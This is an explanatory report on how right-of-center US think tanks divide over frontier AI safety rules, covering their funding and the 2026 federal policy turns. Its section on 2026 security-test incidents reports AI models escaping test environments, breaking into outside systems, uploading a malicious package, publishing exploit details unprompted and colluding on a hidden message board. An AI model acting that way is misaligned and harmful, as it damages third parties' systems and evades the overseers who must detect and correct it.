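# How right-of-center US think tanks divide over AI safety regulation

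## The think tanks, their funding and the rules in dispute

Right-of-center think tanks that advise Washington on technology disagree about whether government should set rules for the most capable AI models. Scholars at the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute oppose most such rules. Samuel Hammond and others at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) want government to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, began as a skeptic of regulation and has since proposed specific safety rules.

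The think tanks are arguing about rules for frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, uses a common definition of these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2024 no longer counts as one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers. Frontier rules are legal duties on frontier developers, aimed at catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

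Such rules vary widely in how much they restrict developers. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before it builds or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. Transparency laws are less restrictive. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can release a model without government permission. Critics of the Trump administration also use the term "de facto licensing" for a system that is officially voluntary but in which developers cannot in practice release a model without government consent.

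The think tanks also disagree over who should write the rules. Several want preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and they backed the 2025 proposal in Congress for a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The federal government already tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements with the models' developers.

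### The four institutes

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, an older free-market think tank, founded the R Street Institute in June 2012. *About R Street* describes its mission as supporting "free markets and limited, effective government" and says it has more than 70 staff. Adam Thierer is its resident AI expert. In its 2025 impact report, R Street takes credit for "originating the idea of an AI moratorium" and reports four appearances before Congress on the subject that year.

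The Abundance Institute, in Utah, is younger and much smaller. Its founder, the lawyer Chris Koopman, earlier helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 that takes the lightly regulated web of the early 1990s as its model for AI. Neil Chilson, a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, heads its AI policy work.

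Cato is the oldest of the four and by far the largest. Ed Crane, Murray Rothbard and the industrialist Charles Koch founded it in 1977, according to Ballotpedia's *Cato Institute*. It is the best-known libertarian think tank in the country. Juan Londoño and several colleagues write about AI there.

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its present name when it relaunched in 2023. It is optimistic about technology but also unusually focused on how well government works. Hammond is its leading voice on the dangers of advanced AI, but he does not speak for the whole institute. Foundation for American Innovation's *About* sets out an "open voice" policy under which staff may disagree in public and FAI generally takes no institutional position. Cato has a similar rule. R Street, by contrast, has an internal process for endorsing bills,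 so it can be more accurate to attribute a position to R Street as an institution than to FAI.

### Who pays for the work

FAI has taken money from donors that support AI-safety work. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $552,500 for FAI in June 2023 to support policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety." In July 2024 it recommended a further $423,500 for the same work as an "exit grant." FAI's own list of past and present supporters includes Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also backs AI-safety work. It also includes long-standing conservative and libertarian donors: the Bradley, Scaife and Searle foundations, DonorsTrust, and Stand Together Trust, which is part of the Koch network. The list gives no amounts.

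The best public evidence of R Street's funding comes from US foundations' tax returns. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a compilation of these returns, records $28.3 million from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave the most, $7.1 million, followed by the Knight Foundation with $2.1 million. The Charles Koch Institute gave $935,000 between 2020 and 2022. Most of the recent grants with a stated purpose were for work unrelated to AI, on power lines, crop insurance, juvenile justice and elections. The closest to AI was an $800,000 grant from Knight in 2024 for technology policy research on the quality of online information. It is harder to tell what Hewlett's money paid for, because the Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2024) records a two-year grant of $1.25 million for general operating support, which R Street could spend on any of its programs.

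Individuals supply most of Cato's income. Cato Institute's unaudited *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* show revenue of $74.3 million in the year to March 2026, including $48.1 million from individuals, $5.6 million from foundations and $1.9 million, or less than 3 percent, from corporations. Grantable's *Cato Institute* lists some of the larger grantmakers for 2024 and 2025, with the Susquehanna Foundation first at $3 million. Two others high on the list, Vanguard Charitable and DonorsTrust, manage accounts for private donors and pass on gifts at their suggestion, so the tax returns name the intermediary but not the donor.

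The Abundance Institute has the thinnest record. Siviq, a directory of nonprofits, lists a single tax filing, for 2024, with revenue of about $7.1 million and assets of $1.5 million, but these totals do not identify its donors. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, mentions the institute while tracing the ties of Koch and other wealthy donors to a wider "abundance" movement. Chilson's career is one such tie. Stand Together's *Neil Chilson* notes that he used to lead technology policy and related grant-making at Stand Together, the philanthropic organization that Koch created. His former job is weaker evidence of a tie than a grant would be.

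Technology companies support institutes on both sides of the argument. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its 2025 list of groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its US policy team, includes all four. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, so being listed indicates little about a group's politics. Meta names the Abundance Institute, Cato and FAI among the outside groups it worked with in 2025. R Street is not on Meta's list, but Meta describes the list as representative, so it may be incomplete. Neither company gives amounts. FAI names Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z among its corporate supporters and event sponsors.

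Critics on each side have used facts like these to argue that money explains the other side's views. *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025), from the climate news site DeSmog, makes this case against the deregulators, citing Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's political arm. In March 2025 the group's analysts told the administration that state AI bills were "couched in fear of the technology" and that government should keep out of the way. Koch's company sells natural gas and has started to build data centers, so it stands to profit from a fast build-out. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge against the safety camp, saying that allies of one AI company finance the organizations that warn the public about AI. The same paper reported,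 in *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, that some conservatives resent left-wing foundations paying for groups that try to shape Republican policy. FAI's grants from Open Philanthropy expose it to the same complaint.

The institutes answer questions about their funding by describing their procedures. Cato Institute's *Funding Sources* rules out contract research and any activity that donors direct. R Street concedes in its impact report that "no research organization is entirely free from outside influence" and relies on a formal process in which its own scholars set the research agenda. FAI has an open voice policy. Outsiders have no easy way to check how well these rules hold. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that backed a Utah transparency bill, told the Examiner that 91 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats supported the bill,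 which does not answer the question about funding.

The simple version of either charge fits the records badly. Google contributes to all four institutes. Koch helped to found Cato, his network has given to R Street and FAI, and the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy came from that network. DeSmog itself traces Koch money to FAI, where Ball became a senior fellow, and to the Mercatus Center, where he had previously worked. Donors who fund both camps cannot explain why the camps differ. FAI's supporters include companies that were on opposing sides in the 2026 midterms. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that a16z's two founders gave $25 million each to a political network opposed to most AI regulation, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group on the safety side.

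FAI and R Street do differ in their AI-safety funding. FAI received money from AI-safety philanthropy, while none of R Street's 25 largest recorded donors specializes in the field. But a funder that wants safety research will look for scholars who already believe in it, so grant records can't show whether the money changed a scholar's mind or followed an existing view. Scholars' dated writings from before June 2023 would be better evidence.

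The funding records also have large gaps. KochDocs' *990s from Charles Koch's Network of Foundations and Organizations* explains that the public portion of a nonprofit's tax return does not name its major donors, which leaves about 65 percent of Cato's revenue without a named source. Technology companies voluntarily list the groups they fund, and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* warns that these lists may be incomplete.

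### How federal policy turned in 2026

The Trump White House was at first friendly to the libertarian institutes. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking it to preempt state AI laws.

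In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug." Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that in May Trump pulled a draft executive order hours before the signing ceremony, over concern that it would slow American firms in their race with China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30 and added a clause against licensing.

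Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain the order to the law firm Skadden's clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model." Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and the order envisages "trusted partners" getting the model before the general public. By its own terms, the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Companies face no penalties for staying out, though Levi and colleagues expect that those that do could lose ground in government contracts.

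Supporters of frontier rules disagreed about what they had gained from the executive order. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* presents it as proof that sufficiently capable models lead even opponents of regulation to regulate. The article also concedes that the scheme covers only cyber risk and does not settle what happens to a model that proves too dangerous. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind developers who don't want to take part.

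Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw both until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the United States now has de facto licensing, with the treatment of Anthropic as the implicit threat behind each later request. The center is a partisan opponent of this president, and its reading of OpenAI's motives is an inference. But the public dates and OpenAI's statement support the narrower claim that one leading developer waited for official consent. Outsiders cannot check the broader claim against the rules, because the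 administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

The sharpest public clash came in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in improving AI capabilities, through cooperation between companies and government regulation. Nicastro (2026) reports in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported the idea, as did Elon Musk, who is usually skeptical of regulation. Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and in further posts he called AI risk a "HOAX."

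Two weeks later, on September 29, he signed an accord on AI safety with leading companies. The accord is voluntary, like the June order, but it sets deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

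## The libertarian case against frontier rules: R Street, the Abundance Institute and Cato

The libertarian institutes welcomed the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, and scholars at the Cato Institute praised its light touch. Critics called the four-page document empty. Chilson (2026) replied in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that it was a "term sheet," the outline of demands that a party brings to a business negotiation. Within two months the administration was drafting a plan to review models before release, and the scholars who had praised the White House were warning the administration to stop.

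### The shared argument

All three institutes start from the premise that people can know little about AI's future. AI is a general-purpose technology, with applications in every industry, and Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that its direction and speed are hard to predict. Even making models larger, the main method of progress at the time, might stop working. Legislators who write detailed rules for such a technology have to guess how people will use it.

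Officials hear far more about harmful products they wrongly allowed than about useful ones they wrongly blocked, because victims complain and few people notice a product that never reached the market. Thierer (2025) made a version of this point to a House judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. He contrasted America's "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one, which he said treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" and has devastated the continent's digital economy.

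Thierer would let companies develop AI models freely and have states punish harmful uses afterward, under the fraud, discrimination and consumer protection laws that already apply to everyone. He cites a 2024 notice from the Massachusetts attorney general confirming that such laws cover AI systems.

The argument about compliance costs comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Chilson applies this to AI, arguing that a start-up can't afford the lawyers and paperwork a new law requires, while a large company can. The point is stronger against broad state laws on "high-risk" AI, which can apply to any business that uses the technology, than against frontier rules. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and places none on a start-up that builds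 an app on someone else's model.

State laws are a further worry. Chilson counted more than 900 AI bills in state legislatures in April 2025, and Thierer more than 1,000 by September, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Thierer fears that companies will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, because they can't easily run a separate product for each state. He calls this the "Sacramento Effect" and argues that it squeezes American developers between state and European rules. Several Democratic governors share some of the concern. Jared Polis of Colorado, for example, signed his state's AI law in 2024 while asking Congress to override laws like it.

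The bill counts overstate the problem, since most bills never become law and Chilson himself calls some of them helpful. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if every company follows California, the country has one standard rather than a patchwork. The complaint is then about who sets the standard and how strict it is, and a single strict federal law wouldn't satisfy Thierer either.

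Competition with China makes delay seem more harmful. In April 2025 Thierer told the House science committee that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up, and Chilson (2026), House testimony from June of that year, cites reports in its footnotes that Chinese models were closing the gap further. But China caught up while American developers needed no license to release a model, so licensing can't explain it. The argument is also stronger against a review before release, which can delay a model by weeks, than against a duty to publish a safety plan, which need not delay it at all.

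### Thierer and the moratorium

Thierer has had the most influence on Congress. On May 29, 2024, he published an essay for R Street proposing a "learning period moratorium," during which government would hold off on new AI rules and watch how the technology developed. R Street put the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. The next month, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill.

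According to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI, the House version would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI. In the Senate, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause," cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, such as a fraud statute that applies to everyone whether or not they use AI.

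Republicans remained divided after the changes. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, and on June 30 Thierer welcomed the compromise as a path forward. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying that the provision would let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

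Thierer blamed the defeat on "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans, in remarks that appear in R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. Blackburn's statement fits that explanation. Opponents also objected that the moratorium took away powers the Tenth Amendment leaves to the states. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues added a practical objection in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a letter from state legislators and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Congress had passed no rules of its own, they argued, so blocking the states would leave nobody in charge.

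Thierer partly answered this objection in his testimony that September. He still wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. But he said CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. Although he opposes licensing, he also suggested that Congress consider "light-touch" federal rules, possibly including transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

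Congress has since moved toward a bargain of this kind. AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, which opposes limits on state AI laws, recounts how Republicans tried again in late 2025 to impose them, this time through the annual defense bill. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

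The details of such a bargain could determine whether state transparency laws survive. Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI found little case law on what that phrase would mean for AI and thought SB 53 would probably not qualify. If a federal law overrode SB 53 without imposing a similar duty, developers would have fewer obligations than they do now.

Thierer has directed his harshest criticism at a bill from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." Thierer and his colleague Nicholas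 Thielman responded in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), objecting to prison terms of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a new cabinet department to monitor and control the technology.

They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. Over the summer he had proposed funding public programs from AI companies' profits, including through a 50 percent public stake in frontier companies, and a pause would shrink those profits. This objection is weak, since someone who thinks superintelligence could be catastrophic can accept less revenue to prevent it. They would have a better case against the bill's definitions. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks."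 Read literally, that could include models already on sale.

### Chilson on competition and the review queue

Chilson's work is mostly about competition. He told the House in April 2025 that 11 developers had built GPT-4-level models during 2024, and that one map of the industry had gained 578 companies in a year. He credits much of this growth to open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run, because they let small companies start from an advanced model without paying to train one. He therefore thinks rules that discourage developers from releasing their weights would be especially harmful.

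His proposals are in tension with the claim that existing law is enough. He asked Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose model developers when other people misuse their models, so that lawsuits don't scare off new companies. But liability law is part of the existing law that is supposed to make frontier rules unnecessary. If Congress shielded developers from these suits and also declined to regulate them, a developer would have less legal reason than it has today to keep its model from helping a criminal attack a hospital.

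Chilson has been more measured about the government's review of new models than opponents of regulation often are. He welcomed the June 2026 executive order's refusal of licensing and its shorter review window. But he pointed out that the order set no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model was covered, or to advise on which "trusted partners" could have it next. A 30-day window can become a much longer wait if officials are slow at either step, and they could use the delay to favor one company over another. He still thought the order might improve on the informal dealings it replaced, which already allowed arbitrary treatment.

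Chilson had raised a practical problem with the earlier 90-day draft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his observation that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, if each review took the full 90 days, the government would have about six models under review at any time. The final order's 30-day limit cuts that to about two, or fewer if most new models fall below the order's threshold for cyber ability. This answers much of his objection, though reviewers would still need enough staff to finish in a month.

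Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, concede that the 90-day draft could slow developers down and let officials pick winners, but they think the cyber risk justifies those drawbacks. They also warn that a government with no settled process will overreach when an attack comes.

### Londoño and voluntary testing

Cato's Juan Londoño had more confidence in the arrangements that existed before the order. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, May 29, 2026), he acknowledged that models such as Mythos could help even an amateur criminal launch a large cyberattack. But he called the White House's change of course a "textbook overcorrection." Models will keep getting stronger, so an administration that tightens the rules after each advance will end up with very strict rules.

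Londoño thought the government already had the tools it needed. He pointed to NIST's voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks and to CAISI, which he described as an "early alert system" that provides some independent check on companies' safety claims. Companies had shown they were willing to cooperate, so he saw no need for a licensing system.

By the autumn, Londoño was discussing what a federal law might look like. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) reviewed a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington State Democrat, and argued that a federal framework could help if it replaced the costly patchwork of state laws. After the November elections, some members of the new Congress wanted much stricter rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) saw this as an opportunity, because any bill would have to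 survive a veto from an administration that says it prefers a light touch. Londoño would accept light-touch legislation that addresses the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation.

His prediction depends on a president whose position changed several times in 2026. Congress can also learn more from a veto threat about what it can't pass than about what it should. The institutes and their critics disagree about whether a federal law should require frontier developers to do anything they don't already do voluntarily, and Londoño's conditions don't settle that question.

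### The security-test incidents of 2026

A series of security incidents soon tested Londoño's confidence in voluntary arrangements. In July OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google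 also confirmed break-ins by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

These cases offer some support for the libertarian view. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing facts about their own products, and Anthropic explained what had gone wrong in enough detail for other companies to learn from it. The victims were identifiable companies that could sue for their losses. Chilson's proposed liability shield would not protect the developers here, because it covers misuse by third parties and these break-ins happened in the developers' own tests. A licensing system might not have helped, because an official who approves a model for release does not supervise the experiments its developer runs beforehand.

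The case for mandatory reporting is that outsiders know only about the incidents that companies disclosed or confirmed, and can't count any that companies kept quiet. A record of voluntary disclosures therefore can't show that voluntary disclosure is complete. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that reporting should be mandatory.

OpenAI also told the European Union's AI regulators about the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Its full title ends "If We're Lucky," which hints that the European reporting requirement has gaps too.

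Existing law also has a gap. The main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at these companies intended a break-in. Victims can still bring civil suits, but only after they discover the intrusion and trace it to the right company. CAISI's agreements don't obviously fill the gap, since Londoño describes them as a check on models before launch and these models caused damage during testing.

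The incidents are therefore better evidence for a duty to report and for rules on how companies contain their tests than for licensing. They most weaken Londoño's May 2026 position that the voluntary tools were enough. Thierer's position is easier to reconcile with them, because a federal duty to report serious incidents is the kind of transparency requirement he told Congress to consider.

### The early internet as a model

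Both Thierer and Londoño cite the early internet as proof that restraint works. Thierer credits bipartisan decisions in the 1990s that let digital technology be "born free," and he argues that America would not lead the world in that technology if 50 state computer bureaus had licensed every aspect of computing. Londoño adds that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw what online commerce would become or how many small businesses would depend on it, and he thinks strict early rules would have been disastrous.

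Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, drew the opposite lesson two weeks before Londoño's article. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, he argues that delay in regulating social media entrenched market power and led to "near irreversible harms." He expects AI to be worse because a few companies control the most advanced models and the computing power needed to compete with them. He points to chatbots that have harmed children and to Mythos, which escaped from a test environment and, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on public websites.

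Thayer wants clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, but says he does not want heavy-handed regulation. His institute also supports voluntary testing. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, Mahmood (2026) praised the June order for letting national security agencies test the most powerful models on a voluntary basis.

The two sides agree that a few powerful companies could come to dominate AI, but they disagree about the cause. Chilson, following Stigler, expects early regulation to protect the leading firms, while Thayer thinks social media companies became too strong to control because regulation came late. Thayer does not show that earlier rules would have prevented this, and he offers no comparison with a country that acted sooner. Chilson's evidence has a weakness too, because his count of new companies covers the whole industry, including thousands that build on other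 people's models, while Thayer is worried about the handful at the frontier.

Londoño is right about foresight, but the point applies to harms as well as benefits. The lawmakers who failed to predict online shopping also failed to predict what social media would do to teenagers. Whether to wait depends on how easily government can correct a mistake later, and Thayer's example suggests that correction gets harder once an industry is large.

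The history also fits Thierer's proposals better than Londoño's reliance on existing tools. As Thierer recounts in his testimony, Congress legislated on the internet in the 1990s, passing the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited what states could do, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. These laws are a precedent for a national AI law that overrides the states.

Online shopping and social media are weak precedents for catastrophic risk. Their harms built up over years, which gave lawmakers time to notice and respond, even if late. A model that lets an amateur attack a power grid could do most of its damage within days of release.

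## The conservative case for preparing government for advanced AI: Samuel Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation

Samuel Hammond worries most that American government is too slow and outdated to cope with change at that speed. He is FAI's chief economist and director of AI policy, and a former libertarian. He was an anarchist in his teens, and in 2015 he moved from rural Canada to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, he explained that he changed his mind because of history, in which property rights, religious freedom and the rule of law had often developed alongside strong states.

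Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in May 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to FAI for AI-safety work. The grant therefore didn't cause his concern, though it may have helped spread it.

### Between disorder and surveillance

Hammond set out his argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. He begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to living without privacy, or they could line their homes and underwear with lead. The government could also ban the glasses, but enforcing the ban would mean inspecting everyone's eyewear. People wouldn't all agree to stop wearing the glasses, because each person gains an advantage by wearing them.

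AI already works a little like the glasses. It can identify people by their walk, or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. Hammond expects it to give individuals and companies powers that only intelligence agencies used to have. Most people won't abuse these powers, but abuse by a small minority can lead to new rules for everyone. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the United States tightened airport security and expanded government surveillance.

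Hammond thinks a frightened government could use AI to watch everybody, an outcome he calls the "AI Leviathan," after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. A slow government could instead lose control. In the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*, he imagines courts jammed with AI-assisted lawsuits and a tax agency that can no longer audit returns. People who can afford it retreat to private cities with their own security, and by the 2040s most of the country outside them is close to anarchy. He also thinks a weak state can become tyrannical. In the second essay, he writes that once governments see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, they "will be tempted to clamp down in a ..."

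Hammond takes his middle position from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. He compares Switzerland, which is highly decentralized but well governed, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the same framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts in any field.

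Staying in the corridor takes state capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge and tools the government needs to carry out what it decides to do. Hammond's 2024 *Ninety-five Theses on AI* calls for "firmware-level" reform of the civil service, government purchasing and the structure of agencies. As an example of how basic the problems are, he said on the podcast that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services couldn't share files across the department because its branches used different systems.

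The historical part of this argument is suggestive but loose. Hammond compares AI to the printing press, which he says helped bring about the English Civil War. Printing was two centuries old by then, so the comparison is a poor guide to how quickly AI could unsettle a government. He replies that the war came just as printed output took off, but he also concedes that its causes were complex, which makes it hard to know how much of the upheaval printing caused. The practical case for reform doesn't depend on the analogy, since an agency that can't share files will struggle with any emergency.

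### Why he calls most AI rules premature

In the *Theses*, Hammond argues that most proposed AI regulations are "ill-conceived or premature." He thinks it unwise to write a comprehensive law while the technology is still changing. He would combine a few targeted rules with broad deregulation of the rest of the economy.

Hammond thinks old laws in fields such as health care, finance and education slow the use of AI the most. AI could also make these laws much stricter without any change to their text. Legislators wrote them expecting officials to catch only some violations, and AI will make violations far easier to find.

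Hammond makes an exception for the leading developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed each of the theses in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* and quoted several on this point. Hammond would identify these developers by how much computing power they use to train a model, and require them to test their models for safety and disclose information about the models. He says that, as a temporary measure, this is "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets."

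Thierer would police harmful uses instead. Mowshowitz sides with Hammond, arguing that rules on uses apply to every business that adopts AI, while rules on training apply only to the few companies that build the largest models. This is a persuasive objection to new AI-specific rules on uses, but a weaker one to Thierer's proposal, which relies on laws that businesses already have to follow.

### What he has supported and opposed

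Hammond has consistently supported oversight of frontier developers. In December 2023, he told the House Oversight Committee that focused attention on the risks of AGI was "fully justified" (Hammond, 2023). In 2025, he told the Center for Humane Technology that he would ideally impose stricter safety rules on AI labs while clearing away much of the regulation in most other sectors. He did not want the government to build advanced AI itself in a secret data center, which he thought would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies.

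He also supports controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which he called in the same interview an important way to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team*, an account of FAI's work in mid-2026, lists an article in which Hammond and his colleague Daniel King call the proposed MATCH Act the "missing piece" in American export controls.

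His position on state laws is less clear. In 2024 he wrote that states should modernize their own agencies and avoid an "incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations," which is close to Thierer's view. But in 2025 he said the proposed moratorium on state AI laws rested on a "faulty assumption" that AI-specific laws were what slowed AI down. He did not take a position on federal preemption in either remark.

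California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes FAI's objection to the bill's "chillingly vague enforcement regime." FAI also called the bill's measures "ostensibly reasonable," so its complaint was mainly about enforcement. The quotation does not name Hammond, and his own views on SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, are unclear.

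In 2024 he also opposed the Biden administration's extra checks on federal agencies' use of AI, arguing that they raised the risk of "systemic government failure." This argument is in tension with FAI's later work. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), Hammond cites his colleagues' warning that untested AI agents on government systems could have "secret loyalties," covertly serving someone other than the government. Testing for those loyalties would require some of the checks he had opposed.

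### From adapting to AI to pacing it

In 2023 Hammond said he was not arguing for a pause in AI development. He expected AI to become easier to control as it grew more powerful, and in 2025 he thought the largest models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years earlier.

By August 2026 Hammond sounded much more worried. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), he compares the state of AI safety to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He points out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Other agents in OpenAI's test systems had been colluding on a hidden message board since early May.

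That summer more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) reprints a long statement by Hammond supporting the idea. Hammond argues that the leading companies are close to automating all AI research. While people do the research, models come out months apart, which gives researchers time to test them and defenders time to fix vulnerable software. Full automation would remove those gaps. He expects it to bring leaps as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months.

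He also extrapolated from past release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He doubted that such a pace made sense and thought new models would stay private by then, so outsiders couldn't check the prediction. A trend line is weak evidence for so large a change, but his case for slowing down doesn't depend on daily releases. It holds whenever new capabilities arrive faster than testers and defenders can respond.

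Hammond proposes an industry consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. Its members would share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent testing and monitor how they use new models internally. The consortium would also enforce coordinated delays. He sets aside the problem of China until American companies have solved their own coordination problem.

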